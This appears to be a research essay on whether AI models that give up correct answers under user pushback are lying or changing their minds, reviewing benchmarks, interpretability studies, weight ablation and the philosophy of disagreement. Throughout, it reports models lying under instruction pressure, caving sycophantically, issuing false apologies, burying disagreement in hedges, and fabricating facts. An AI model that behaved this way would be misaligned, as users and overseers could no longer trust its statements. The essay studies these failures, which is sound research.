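People often say things they do not believe without being dishonest, so S ≠ B is not enough to establish dishonesty. If a user asks for a scene in which a muddled schoolteacher insists that the answer is Saturn, the assistant writes a sentence it does not believe but deceives nobody. S must also be an assertion, something the listener may reasonably take as the speaker's own view. Ren and colleagues therefore excluded obvious role-play and silly requests, such as an instruction to say that the moon is made of cheese.

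Playing a role doesn't excuse a false statement if the listener doesn't know about the role. In the MASK examples with confidential facts, the model's instructions encourage it to give a false account, and the user takes the reply at face value. The same applies to an assistant that abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. Even if it could be described as playing a deferential character, the user had no reason to think so.

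Arguing a side on request seems just as innocent when the person who asks is the only audience. A student who asks for the best case for Saturn to prepare for a debate learns nothing false about the assistant's own view. The case is harder when the text is meant for someone else. Ren and colleagues count a false press statement as a lie because it could deceive its readers, even though the person who ordered it knows it is false. One could call that helping with a deception, which is a serious fault but different from misreporting to the user. According to Scale Labs, about half of the disinformation prompts openly ask for the false position, as do 15 to 25% of the prompts in most other types. A MASK lie rate therefore combines obedience to dishonest requests with dishonesty towards the person asking, and only the second resembles caving to a user who disagrees.

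An assistant can also concede in words and keep its answer: "You're right, I apologise for my mistake. The planet with the shortest day is Jupiter." On the question about planets, S still equals B. But the apology is a false assertion, because the assistant made no mistake. A user who reads only the first sentence will believe that Jupiter was wrong. The apologies that Sharma and colleagues counted separately from changed answers can therefore still do harm, even though they are not caving. An assistant can grant that the answer is surprising without conceding anything false.

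Belief also comes in degrees, which the simple comparison of S with B ignores. Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. Such an answer may match the model's best guess but overstate its confidence in that guess. If an assistant claims to be certain of an answer about Jupiter that it only weakly believes, then expresses grave doubts as soon as the user disagrees, it may have misstated its confidence both times.

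### Hedging until the answer disappears

Instead of switching its answer to Saturn, an assistant might reply that the user raises a good point and that there are several ways to define a day. It has then stopped expressing its belief without contradicting it. MASK would classify this reply as an evasion, and someone who appears to be one of the benchmark's creators concedes in a comment on *The MASK Benchmark* that lies of omission go into the same category.

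*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines how much of a model's assessment reaches the user when the model words it indirectly. The researchers took exam questions in five languages, turned the wrong options into false statements and quoted these in ordinary requests, either from a student preparing for an exam who wanted search terms or from a professor who wanted academic papers. For comparison, they asked each model directly whether the statements were true. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and labelled individual phrases in the replies as outright refutation, indirect disagreement, praise or confirmation.

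The models disagreed with the false statement in 65.3% of their replies to the students and professors. Most disagreed less often than when asked directly, so ignorance does not explain all of their failures to disagree. They were also less willing to dispute a statement from a textbook than one from a friend. When they did disagree, typically fewer than half of the replies refuted the statement outright, and others said something like "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". Of all replies to these requests, 29.4% mixed disagreement with praise or confirmation, as did 60.1% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The replies averaged 46.7 lines, with the disagreement in two or three of them.

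The researchers then tested the effect on 300 paid participants, who spoke English, German or Chinese. Each participant saw five replies of one kind: outright refutation, indirect disagreement, affirmation followed by indirect disagreement, or affirmation alone. They rated the accuracy of each false statement before and after reading the reply. Among English and German speakers, only outright refutation reliably lowered the ratings. Unexpectedly, only affirmation followed by indirect disagreement made a significant difference among Chinese speakers.

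After reading an indirect reply, English speakers marked the false statement as inaccurate in 28.7% of ratings and German speakers in 28.6%. Outright refutation raised these figures to only 46.7% and 43.8%.

These users had put a false statement in their first message and had not disputed an earlier answer, so the experiment doesn't measure how often assistants hedge under pushback. It does show that a reply can contain the model's disagreement without most readers recognizing it. A stricter standard of honesty might require that an ordinary reader be able to tell from the reply what the model's assessment is. An assistant that qualifies its answer about Jupiter so heavily that the answer becomes unclear would fail that standard. It cannot be the whole test, though, because more than half of the ratings in those two groups did not mark the statement as inaccurate even after a plain refutation.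 The material was technical and the replies were long, and a reader may miss an honest sentence.

Starting the models' output with "Wait a minute" made them dispute false statements more often, and in English, some then did so as often as when asked directly. It did not always remove the hedging and flattery. It also sometimes led the models to dispute true statements, and users can't tell which statements are false from an assistant that objects to everything.

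Anthropic's audit of Opus 5 scored deception and sycophancy separately. It defined "user deception" as unprompted, intentional deception of users, and sycophancy as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition", which would cover a needless apology. It also gave separate scores for important omissions and for evasive or overly hedged answers on controversial topics. An assistant that gives way with no evident wish to mislead would therefore seem to count as sycophantic rather than deceptive.

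### Whether dishonesty requires an intention

Ren and colleagues define lying as making a statement S that differs from what the speaker believes, "with the intent of causing a receiver to believe S is true". They add that some definitions also require an intention to mislead. They chose situations in which a false reply would plausibly deceive someone and assumed that intent was present, without checking for either kind.

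The researchers do offer some evidence that the models recognise the falsehood. After GPT-4o had replied to a pressure prompt, they sent a follow-up message that removed the pressure, for instance by taking the model out of its persona, and asked whether it had lied. Its answers matched their verdicts in 83.6% of the cases they had classed as plainly honest or plainly dishonest. Confessing every time would have matched about 67%, the share of those replies that were lies. GPT-4o could therefore distinguish its false statements from its true ones fairly well when asked afterwards, but this does not show that it meant to deceive anyone.

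Anthropic found something similar in Opus 5, using a tool that turns a model's activations into short English descriptions. It applied the tool mainly to conversations that its monitoring had flagged as concerning. When the model invented facts, its activations often represented the content as a fabrication. The activations came from an early version of the model, and a language model did much of the interpreting. Again, the finding is more about whether the model knew the content was false than about why the model produced it.

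Ren and colleagues address the question of purpose more directly by asking why some models lie more than others. They had models choose between pairs of outcomes and inferred from the choices how much each model valued honest conduct, such as returning a lost wallet, compared with dishonest conduct, such as falsifying a financial report. Models that valued honesty more lied less on MASK. This fits the idea that a model lies when it values honesty less than its other goals, though a correlation across models cannot show that any particular lie served a goal.

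It would be strange to look for an intention to mislead when an assistant caves, because the user already doubts that Jupiter is the right answer and the assistant has no need to create a false belief. A better comparison is a guest who tells his host "Yes, you're quite right" to keep the evening pleasant. He may not care what the host believes about the planets, but most people would still call him insincere, because he presents as his own an opinion he does not hold. He does intend the host to believe he means it, since the agreement would not please the host otherwise.

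We don't know whether an assistant intends even that much, and Ye and colleagues have good reason not to assume it does. If it has no intentions, "lie" is the wrong word, and the blame that goes with it is misplaced. But the working definition of honesty doesn't mention intention, so by that definition the report is still dishonest, because it doesn't match the model's assessment.

The absence of intent to deceive would make a practical difference to developers. A system that meant to deceive might keep to the correct answer, Jupiter, whenever it suspected a test and give way when it did not. A system that had merely learned to agree would probably give way whenever a user disagreed, so repeated testing should reveal the problem. In either case, the charge of dishonesty holds only if the model still believes the answer is Jupiter when it says Saturn, and asking it again in a new conversation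 cannot establish that.

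## False report or change of mind

A new conversation can show what an assistant answers when nobody disagrees, but not what its assessment was when it gave in to the user's objection. It may still have favoured Jupiter while it wrote Saturn, or the objection may have changed its assessment for the rest of the conversation. The third premise assumes that the assessment usually does not change.

Some experiments build the same assumption into their definitions. According to *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Kim and colleagues treat a model's first response as its assessment and any later change of position as sycophancy. This makes sycophancy easy to count, but it assumes, without checking, that the model hasn't changed its mind.

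### Two accounts and their predictions

On the false-report account, the model still favours Jupiter but answers Saturn because agreement pleases the user. On the change-of-mind account, the model treats the user's claim as information about the planets, gives it far too much weight and comes to favour Saturn. The conversation reads the same either way, but the accounts predict different results in other tests.

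| Test | False report predicts | Change of mind predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Read the activations as the model answers | They still favour the correct answer | They favour the answer given |
| Attribute the claim to someone other than the user | The claim has little effect | The effect remains, and grows with the source's reliability |
| Hide the reply from the user | The model gives way less often | Nothing changes |
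| Make the model defer less to users | It can still learn from good sources | It learns less from good sources too |

### Watching an answer form

A language model computes its next word in a series of steps called layers, each of which adjusts the activations it receives from the one before. Normally only the last layer's activations are converted into scores for possible words. A technique called the logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, such as layer 10 or layer 20, so a researcher can see how the scores change from layer to layer.

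Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small open models four-option exam questions, either plain or preceded by a user's opinion such as "I believe the right answer is B". The opinion was always wrong. The models agreed with it on 63.7% of questions on average, which includes some questions they would have got wrong anyway. The researchers then applied the logit lens to two of the models and rescaled each option's score l at every layer:

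DS(x) = (l(x) − l(min)) / (l(max) − l(min))

The result is 1 for the option the layer ranks highest and 0 for the one it ranks lowest. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first ten layers favoured neither the correct answer nor the user's. Between layers 16 and 19, the correct answer began to score higher when the question was asked alone, and the user's answer did when the question included the user's opinion. In the second case, Wang and colleagues write, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". That finding fits a change of mind better than the overriding that their title describes, because the model had no strong preference for the correct answer to override.

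They also copied activations from one version of a question into the other. Inserting activations from the plain version reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, and the reverse swap induced agreement. But they made the swap at layer 32, the model's last layer, where the answer is nearly complete. The result confirms that the late activations determine the output, but it shows little about how the model produced those activations.

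Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, examined earlier stages of processing in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly without a user opinion and incorrectly with one. They also wrote a third version of each question, with no opinion, in which they swapped the letters of two options so that the correct answer moved, for example, from D to B. The model's answer changes in this version too, but because the correct letter has changed. Comparing the two changes separates the effect of the opinion from the ordinary process of choosing an answer.

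The researchers copied activations from the plain version into each of the others, one layer at a time, and measured how far this restored the original answer:

recovery = (Δ(patched) − Δ(changed)) / (Δ(plain) − Δ(changed))

Here Δ is the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one, so recovery is 0 if the copying has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the original answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, when only the letters had moved, recovery stayed near zero until layer 17 and then jumped, which indicates that the model selects an answer at about that layer. With a user's opinion, recovery began to rise around layer 12, so the opinion was already affecting the computation several layers before the model selected an answer.

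Chen and colleagues traced this to attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. A few early heads carried the user's opinion, and later heads that normally retrieve the correct answer then retrieved the user's answer instead. Disabling a small set of the early heads removed most of Llama's agreement and barely affected its accuracy on plain questions, though in the other two models the opinion was spread over more heads. Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same when the user gave his opinion only after the model had answered, so the result is not limited to opinions stated at the outset. In these cases, the model seems to have retrieved the wrong answer rather than retrieving Jupiter and withholding it.

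When the user named no alternative and wrote just "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", only four of the ten most influential heads were the same as when the user named one. Several of the others strongly encoded the correct answer after the objection, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress that answer. This is the closest their evidence comes to showing a false report, and the standard test of caving uses this wording for the objection.

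### Why a readable answer need not be a belief

Those heads may encode D only as the answer in dispute. When the user objected, the conversation already contained the model's first answer, and a model can't withdraw D without keeping track of which option it is withdrawing. The heads could therefore encode D even if the model had been persuaded that D was wrong.

The same caution applies to a correct answer found in a model's early layers. Suppose the logit lens showed Jupiter as the leading answer at layer 15 and Saturn at the last layer. The model might know the answer and misreport it. It might equally start from what it learned in training, then revise its estimate in light of the user's claim. Similarly, a doctor who sees a shadow on a scan may think of a fracture, then rule it out after reading the patient's notes, so she no longer believes it when she writes the report. To show that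 the model's belief survived, a researcher would have to find the correct answer in the late layers, in a form that the model uses when it asserts things.

Failing to find the correct answer there would also leave open whether the model had changed its mind. Chen and colleagues point out that the logit lens detects only information that is ready to become output, and a model could hold the correct answer in some other form.

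*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) states the false-report account in its title and identifies attention heads involved in both sycophancy and lying. Chen and colleagues object that the search for these heads compared correct opinions with incorrect ones, so the heads probably respond to truth rather than to the user's opinion. If so, the model has at least detected that the opinion is false, but it could still accept the opinion later in the same computation.

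### Whether caving looks like lying from the inside

If an assistant is lying when it answers "Saturn", its activations might resemble those it produces for other falsehoods. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. They asked the model science and mathematics questions without any context and took its answers as its beliefs. They then repeated the questions with a short biography of an expert, such as a physics professor at Stanford, who favoured a particular answer. When the model switched to the expert's answer, they classed the reply as a sycophantic lie.

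They paired each lie with a control that had the same question and biography, except that the expert favoured the model's original answer and the model kept it. The model agrees with the user in both halves of a pair, so a probe can't separate them just by detecting agreement. The model switched answers on only 8.5% of questions, and less often when its original answer was correct or confident. Keeping only pairs with confident original answers, or only pairs with correct ones, gave much the same results.

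The researchers trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on one kind generally worked on the others, but all did poorly on the sycophantic answers, with an AUROC of about 0.55. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen false answer as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model's activations did not mark the sycophantic answers as false as they do "Berlin is the capital of France". We would expect this if the model had changed its mind and come to accept the user's answer.

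The rest of the evidence fits that account less well. A probe trained on the sycophantic pairs separated them with an AUROC above 0.95, and a probe trained on all the kinds of statement together worked on every kind. The activations must therefore differ between agreeing with a user who contradicts the model's original answer and agreeing with one who shares it. Ying and colleagues conclude that chat models represent when they are being sycophantic. The difference could also reflect the conflict between the user's view and the model's original answer. Similarly, a person who changes his mind because of what an expert tells him usually knows that he has done so, but he isn't lying when he repeats it.

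Chat training seems to have widened the gap between sycophantic answers and other falsehoods. Probes trained on ordinary truths reached an AUROC of 0.74 on the 70B model's sycophantic answers before chat training and 0.62 after it. The training might have taught the model to accept what users tell it as true, or it might have taught a separate routine for agreeing with them. Ying and colleagues also adjusted the activations of a smaller Llama model along a direction that separates truth from falsehood in all the datasets. This slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions. A probe that works on all the datasets may therefore detect something that the model does not use to produce its assertions.

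The name "sycophantic lying" is accurate only if the model still believed its answer to the plain question when it gave the other one. Tran's test of a small Qwen model provides better evidence for that, because the model rated the wrong answers it had just switched to as very probably false.

### Who makes the claim and who sees the reply

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) make the most developed case that a model changes its mind when it gives in to a user. They use "in-context updating" to mean the way models revise answers based on information supplied during a conversation. They argue that factual sycophancy, endorsing a false claim because the user appears to believe it, is a failure of this generally useful process.

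Their main experiments used four recent commercial models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra) and multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly. They added to each question a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model found most plausible. Depending on the version, the endorsement came from the user, a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent experts or a lookup tool that the model itself called.

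All of these sources changed some answers, but professors, textbooks and the other apparently credible sources changed far more of them than the user's own belief did. When the researchers described a source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, the models followed it more often as the figure rose. A result from the lookup tool was particularly influential, and most models accepted a user's report that the tool had returned the same result nearly as often. The same patterns appeared when the user challenged an answer the model had already given.

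The next experiment is evidence against the explanation that models follow a textbook the user quotes in order to please the user, who probably agrees with it. The user stated one wrong answer as his own belief and said that a professor had given a different wrong answer. The researchers swapped the two answers to balance the comparison. When the models abandoned their original answer for one of these, they more often chose the answer from the more credible source, in many cases by a large margin. If they had been trying to please the user, they would have chosen the user's answer.

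The user still has some special influence. Models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from the user's friend. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in their small models, which agreed with an expert more often, by 13.6% on average, when the expert wrote "I believe" than when the prompt described the expert as "they". The expertise is the same in both versions, so evidence alone doesn't explain the difference.

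Their models also gave almost the same weight to beginners as to professors, with differences of at most 4.4% in any model. This conflicts with the finding that credible sources have more influence, unless the newer and larger models judge credibility better or treat a user's claims about himself differently from a report about someone else. A model that ignores credentials can still be changing its mind, but with little regard for the quality of the evidence.

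Shapira and colleagues next varied who would see the reply. In one condition, they told the model that the user would read its answer and could respond. In the other, only an independent grader would see the answer, and the user could never learn it. In both, the model's score depended only on factual correctness. If the model gives way by reporting falsely to please the user, it should give way less when the user will never see its answer.

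The user's wrong belief shifted the models' answers by a similar amount in both conditions. This result would be uninformative if the models had ignored the instructions about who would see the reply, so the researchers quizzed them on that point. They also gave the models a second decision, in which RELAY earned points only if the reply reached the user and SAFE earned a fixed number either way. In half of the versions, the better choice depended on who would see the reply. Shapira and colleagues report that the models understood who would see it and used that information when it mattered to the decision.

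This is good evidence against a calculated bid for approval, but weaker evidence against a habit of agreeing. People who apologise by reflex do so even when nobody is there, and a model that training has rewarded for agreement might agree whoever is watching, without changing its assessment. The professor experiment provides some evidence against this explanation, because a habit of agreeing with the user should have favoured the user's answer.

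### Less deference to users, less learning from sources

If giving way to users is a form of updating, a model that does it less may also respond less to good evidence. Shapira and colleagues tested this by adding questions that the model had first answered wrongly and having the user or a credible source endorse the correct answer. These corrections made up half of the items. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer on 21% of items and Sonnet 5 on 78%. When the suggestion came from a credible source, they adopted it on 27% and 98%.

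None of these figures is a cave rate, because each combines harmful changes with helpful ones, but they do limit what the separate rates could be. Sonnet 5 averaged 78%, so it must have abandoned at least 56% of its correct answers, even if it accepted every helpful correction from users. Opus 5 abandoned at most 42%, and possibly far fewer. But it averaged only 27% for credible sources, so it accepted at most 54% of their helpful corrections. Opus 5 looks much better than Sonnet 5 by the usual measure of sycophancy, partly because it tends to resist corrections whether they are right or wrong.

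Comparing models could mislead, because a model that is surer of its first answers will resist everyone. The researchers therefore also changed the behaviour of individual models, using instructions such as "Try to avoid being overly agreeable" and, for two small open models, adjustments to the activations. Although the instructions mentioned only the user, the models became less willing to follow credible sources as well as users. The two declines were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones. An instruction that only stopped a model from flattering users should not have changed how it responded to a textbook.

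### Removing a thousand weights

Behaviours can move together without sharing a cause, so Shapira and colleagues intervened inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They looked for individual parameters, or weights, whose removal would make sycophantic replies less likely. Let ℓ be the model's loss on a given reply, which is higher the less probable the model makes that reply. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss by approximately

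−w · ∂ℓ/∂w

The researchers averaged this quantity over 512 examples in which the model had given way to a user who named a wrong answer or doubted the right one. Removing a weight with a high average should suppress such replies. They also averaged the size of the change, ignoring its direction, over 512 examples of ordinary questions and instructions, and excluded the weights that scored highest there from removal. They then set the 1,000 best remaining candidates to zero, about one in ten million of the weights they considered. No example in either set involved a credible source.

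When the user challenged the model's answers to new questions, Llama gave way 48.6% of the time after the intervention, down from 84.7%, and Qwen 14.8%, down from 38.1%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location had almost no effect. Both models lost less than four percentage points on twelve tests of reading, knowledge, coding and learning from examples, so the intervention had not simply damaged them.

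It did make them less responsive to reliable sources. The table gives the average shift in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), that each kind of claim produced before and after the removal. An increase of about 0.7 doubles the odds of an answer. Every shift is in the direction the claim encouraged.

| Claim | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
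| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| User doubts a right answer | 3.33 | 2.97 | 14.05 | 8.53 |
| Reliable source doubts a wrong answer | 1.84 | 1.57 | 17.20 | 11.29 |

In Llama, the removal weakened helpful assertions from reliable sources by 53% and wrong assertions from users by only 35%. In Qwen, it did more good than harm, weakening the helpful assertions by 25% and the wrong ones by 42%. It also reduced the effect of bare doubt from the user by 39% in Qwen but only 11% in Llama. The small reduction in Llama fits Chen and colleagues' finding, from the same Llama model, that bare doubt works mostly through different heads.

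Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. Of the 1,000 weights selected, 38.8% in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen were also in the original set. Selecting for sycophancy again with new examples gave overlaps of 84.7% and 69.9%, while selecting for factual recall gave about 1%. The overlap for reliable-source claims is therefore well above chance, but most of the weights differ.

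The change-of-mind account predicts this kind of sharing, but a false report might also need some of the same parts of the model. To flatter a user who believes the answer is Saturn, a model must identify the planet the user named and carry that information to the point where it writes its reply. It must do the same to learn the answer from a textbook. Damage to the parts that carry the information would therefore weaken both flattery and learning, even if only learning changed the model's assessment.

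### Gullibility and insincerity

An assistant that has come to believe the answer is Saturn is honest but wrong when it says Saturn. It was gullible, because it let a user's unsupported word outweigh what it had learned about the planets. An assistant is insincere only if it says Saturn while still favouring Jupiter, so the second premise's charge of dishonesty could apply only in that case.

A gullible assistant can still be dishonest about how it changed its mind. If it says it checked its figures and found a mistake when it did neither, that statement is false whatever it now believes about Saturn. Its written reasoning may not help the user judge whether the change was real. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text and found that their reasoning often followed the user's pressure. When the pressure took the form of a statement, the rate at which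 this happened ranged from 31.49% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 78.88% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Such reasoning may record a real change of mind, or the model may have written it to support a conclusion it had already adopted.

Each account could be true of different cases. When the user names a wrong answer, most of the evidence favours a change of mind, in which the model gives the user's view more weight than is justified. This is most plausible where the model was uncertain to begin with. When the user only expresses doubt, the case for a false report is stronger, though it rests on a few attention heads in small models and on an inference about what they do. The model's wording could be identical in both cases. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed modes of sycophancy across 948 situations. A classifier given only the text identified the mode with 57.8%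 accuracy, while the models' activations separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onward.

Both faults can occur in a single reply. Suppose a user objects without giving any evidence, the assistant's confidence in Jupiter falls from 95% to 60%, and it then answers Saturn. The assistant was gullible to lower its confidence that much, and insincere to give an answer it still thought less likely than Jupiter. To be truthful, the assistant should have said that the answer was probably Jupiter but that it was less sure than before.

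For caving in the narrow sense, the most useful next experiment would be to repeat the private-grader test with "Are you sure?" as the objection. In Shapira and colleagues' test, the user stated a particular wrong answer, which gave the model something to update on. "Are you sure?" contains no alternative answer, so if a model kept its answer in private but dropped it in front of the user, it would be hard to say that the model had changed its mind.

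## When a model should change its answer

Part of the third premise is that an objection without supporting reasons gives a model no good reason to change its answer. Taken literally, this is too strong, because people probably object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. How much an objection should count depends on the model's confidence in its original answer and on who is objecting.

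### Why the standard mentions correct answers

Researchers define caving as giving up a correct answer, but no assistant can follow the rule "keep your answer if it is correct", because it can't distinguish correct answers from mistaken ones that it holds with equal confidence. If a well-calibrated assistant is 90% confident in each of a hundred answers, about ten are wrong, and its confidence levels don't show which ones.

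A model can follow the rule of changing its answer only as far as the information it now has supports a change. Such a change is a warranted revision, even if the new answer later proves false. Suppose a model correctly says that Jupiter rotates faster than Saturn, and the user quotes a reputable astronomy textbook in which a misprint has swapped the two rotation periods. If the model cannot detect the misprint, it may reasonably switch to Saturn. It hasn't caved, because the user gave it a good reason to change its answer. If a model instead starts with Saturn and switches to Jupiter because the user sounds annoyed, it has reached the correct answer by luck.

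Researchers count correct answers because they can check them against an answer key, while judging what the evidence supported takes much more work. Over many questions, the count is a fair guide to whether a model changes its answers for good reasons. If users offer no relevant evidence and the model still often drops correct answers, it is probably revising without a reason. The count is less useful for judging a single conversation.

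### How much an objection is worth

Bayes' rule gives the size of a warranted change. It is easiest to apply to odds, the chance that the answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

odds after = odds before × (chance of an objection if right / chance of an objection if wrong)

Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the answer is Jupiter, or odds of 9 to 1. The user objects to 60% of the wrong answers he hears and to 20% of the right ones. His objection multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.60, or one third, leaving 3 to 1. The assistant should now be 75% sure, so it should keep its answer but express less confidence.

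Now suppose the user is a planetary scientist who objects to 80% of wrong answers and only 4% of right ones. The multiplier is 0.04/0.80, or one twentieth, so the odds fall to 0.45 to 1, a probability of about 31%. The assistant should switch if most of the remaining 69% belongs to one other planet, such as Saturn. If that 69% were spread evenly over three other planets, each would have 23% and Jupiter would still be the best guess. An objection that names no alternative therefore has to be especially strong to justify a particular new answer.

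These rates are invented, but the rule shows when a switch is justified. If the assistant is 90% sure, an objection brings it below even odds only if the objector is more than nine times as likely to dispute a wrong answer as a right one. At 99%, the ratio has to exceed 99. Few people who say only "I don't think that's right" can be that reliable. But even a very weak objection could justify a switch on the questions where MUSE found that a model's answers varied from sample to sample.

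Repeating an objection adds almost no evidence. If each repetition were independent evidence, the ordinary user could lower the assistant's confidence from 75% to 50% and then to 25% by repeating the objection twice. But a user who objects once will probably object again whether or not the answer is right. If he does so 95% of the time when the answer is wrong and 90% of the time when it is right, the second objection lowers the assistant's confidence only from 75% to about 74%. A model that keeps its answer for three turns and changes it on the fourth has usually received no new evidence about the question in between.

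The standard test differs from this example because the researchers send the same objection after every answer, right or wrong, so the objection gives no evidence of whether the answer is correct. A model can't be expected to know that, and it may sensibly lower its confidence somewhat, as it would with an ordinary user. But that rarely excuses changing a well-supported answer to a wrong one.

### Disagreement between equals

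Philosophers have debated how to respond to disagreement between "epistemic peers". Kelly uses the term for people who are equals in intellectual virtues, such as intelligence and thoroughness, and in their exposure to the relevant evidence and arguments.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines splitting a restaurant bill evenly with four friends after adding a 20% tip. He works out in his head that each person owes $43, but one friend gets $45. The two have been right equally often in their many past disagreements over bills, and neither is unusually tired or confident tonight. Christensen thinks he should lower his confidence in $43 until he regards the two figures as about equally likely.

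Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, which holds that when a peer disagrees with you, you should think it no more likely that you are right than that she is. Otherwise, he argues, you could reach the absurd conclusion that you were the better judge just by noting your disagreements and assuming that she had made most of the mistakes. An assistant that assumed this about its users would grow more confident in itself with each dispute, without checking who was right.

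The main worry about the equal weight view is spinelessness. Informed people disagree about most interesting questions, so the view seems to require suspending judgment on nearly all of them. Elga accepts that it seems to require this but denies that it does. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, raises a different problem for the view, which he states as a rule to move one's confidence halfway to a disagreeing peer's. Since not all philosophers accept the rule, anyone who follows it has to become less confident in the rule itself.

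Kelly rejects equal weight in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010). On his "Total Evidence View", what you should believe depends on all your evidence, including the original evidence and the fact that a peer read it differently. The original evidence can favour one side. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* describes this as an asymmetry that would entitle one peer to give his own opinion extra weight, but still defends something close to equal weight.

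Suppose an assistant considers the user a peer on astronomy, and the user is as sure that the answer is Saturn as the assistant is that it's Jupiter. On the equal weight view, the assistant should treat the two answers as equally likely and say that it can't decide between them. On Kelly's view, it could remain more confident in Jupiter if the rotation periods it had seen clearly supported that answer. Neither view supports switching to Saturn, which would give the user's judgment more weight than a peer's. Defending the switch therefore requires treating the user as the better judge.

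Sometimes the user is the better judge. Christensen says that if he remembers eating bacon and eggs and a friend suspects he had cereal, he need not change his mind, since the friend lacks his evidence. In a conversation about the user's breakfast, the assistant is in the friend's position and should accept what the user tells it. But the assistant will often have better evidence than the user about the rotation of planets.

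Elga also covers advisers whose judgment you trust completely but who lack some of your information. You should then adopt the opinion they would have if they knew what you know:

P(H | the adviser's probabilities are P′) = P′(H | X)

Here H is the claim in question and X is your extra information. In Elga's example, a forecaster gives rain a 5% chance because she doesn't know that he has been secretly seeding the clouds. He should adopt the forecast she would make if she knew. Likewise, an assistant that defers to an astronomer's judgment should check whether she has seen the assistant's measurements. Elga adds that complete deference is rarely reasonable, because even a trusted forecaster loses her authority if she predicts a rain of eggplants.

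He leaves aside how to judge the quality of an adviser, which he calls a huge and "domain-specific" matter. For an assistant, making that judgment is often the hardest part, because it may have no information about the user except their messages.

### How far the user's opinion moves a model

One clue a model has is how certain the user claims to be. *Ask Don't Tell*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested how this affects sycophancy in GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers wrote yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then reworded each as statements, some plain, some beginning "I believe" and others "I am convinced". Two language models graded the replies for sycophancy.

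Messages phrased as questions drew almost no sycophancy, and the other versions scored 24 percentage points higher on the graders' scale. Among the other versions, plain statements produced the least sycophancy and convictions the most. "I believe" also produced more sycophancy than "the user believes". Instructing a model to rephrase the user's message as a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

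People who say they are sure may be right more often than people who are guessing, so a model that gave somewhat more weight to a confident user would not necessarily be making a mistake. But the graders scored replies for excessive agreement, and the questions had no clear factual answer, so there was little for a confident user to be right about. Each test was also a single message, so the result may not apply to a user who disputes a model's earlier answer about Jupiter.

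Some test prompts by Yao and colleagues separate evidence from pressure more clearly. In one, a professor is "really hoping" that a certain option is correct. That hope should not affect a factual answer, however eminent the professor is. In another, the user offers a guess but says he is nearly always wrong about such questions. A model that weighs evidence should give that guess very little credit, while a model that simply agrees with users would treat it like any other guess.

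Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, measure the user's extra influence directly. Models estimated probabilities for uncertain questions, such as whether a negotiation would end in a deal, whether an action was moral, or whether a custom was acceptable in a given country. Each model gave an estimate with no opinion in the prompt, then with a prediction from a named third party, and then with the same prediction from the user. The difference between the last two estimates is the user's extra influence, because only the source of the prediction changed.

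The researchers expressed these shifts in log-odds. A third party's prediction moved GPT-4o mini by 0.32, and attributing the prediction to the user added 0.08. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 0.08 and 0.07. GPT-4o mini's total shift would make it look more than twice as sycophantic as Haiku, though the user's extra influence was almost the same in both. In Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, the third party had no significant effect and the user added 1.16, enough to triple the odds.

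The separation isn't perfect. Atwell and colleagues note that quoting only one person's opinion may hint that the user shares it, so some of the effect attributed to the third party could be deference to the user.

Their second measure asks whether a model's estimates fit together. The model states how likely an outcome X is, and how likely some piece of evidence E would be if X were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model ought to assign to X after seeing E:

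P*(X|E) = P(E|X)P(X) / [P(E|X)P(X) + P(E|¬X)(1 − P(X))]

The error is the typical gap between this figure and the probability the model gives. The method needs no answer key, so it also works for moral questions. Before anyone's opinion was added to the prompt, the error already averaged about 20 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and 27 for Haiku. Adding the user's opinion changed these averages by about one point or less.

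The averages combine increases and decreases in error. When a model's estimate for X was already above the Bayesian figure and the user's opinion raised it further, the error necessarily grew. When the estimate started too low, the opinion usually reduced the error, which Atwell and colleagues describe as being right for the wrong reason. The measure is a flawed test of warranted revision because P*(X|E) includes the evidence E but not the opinion, so a model that gave a reliable person's view its proper weight could still be marked as wrong.

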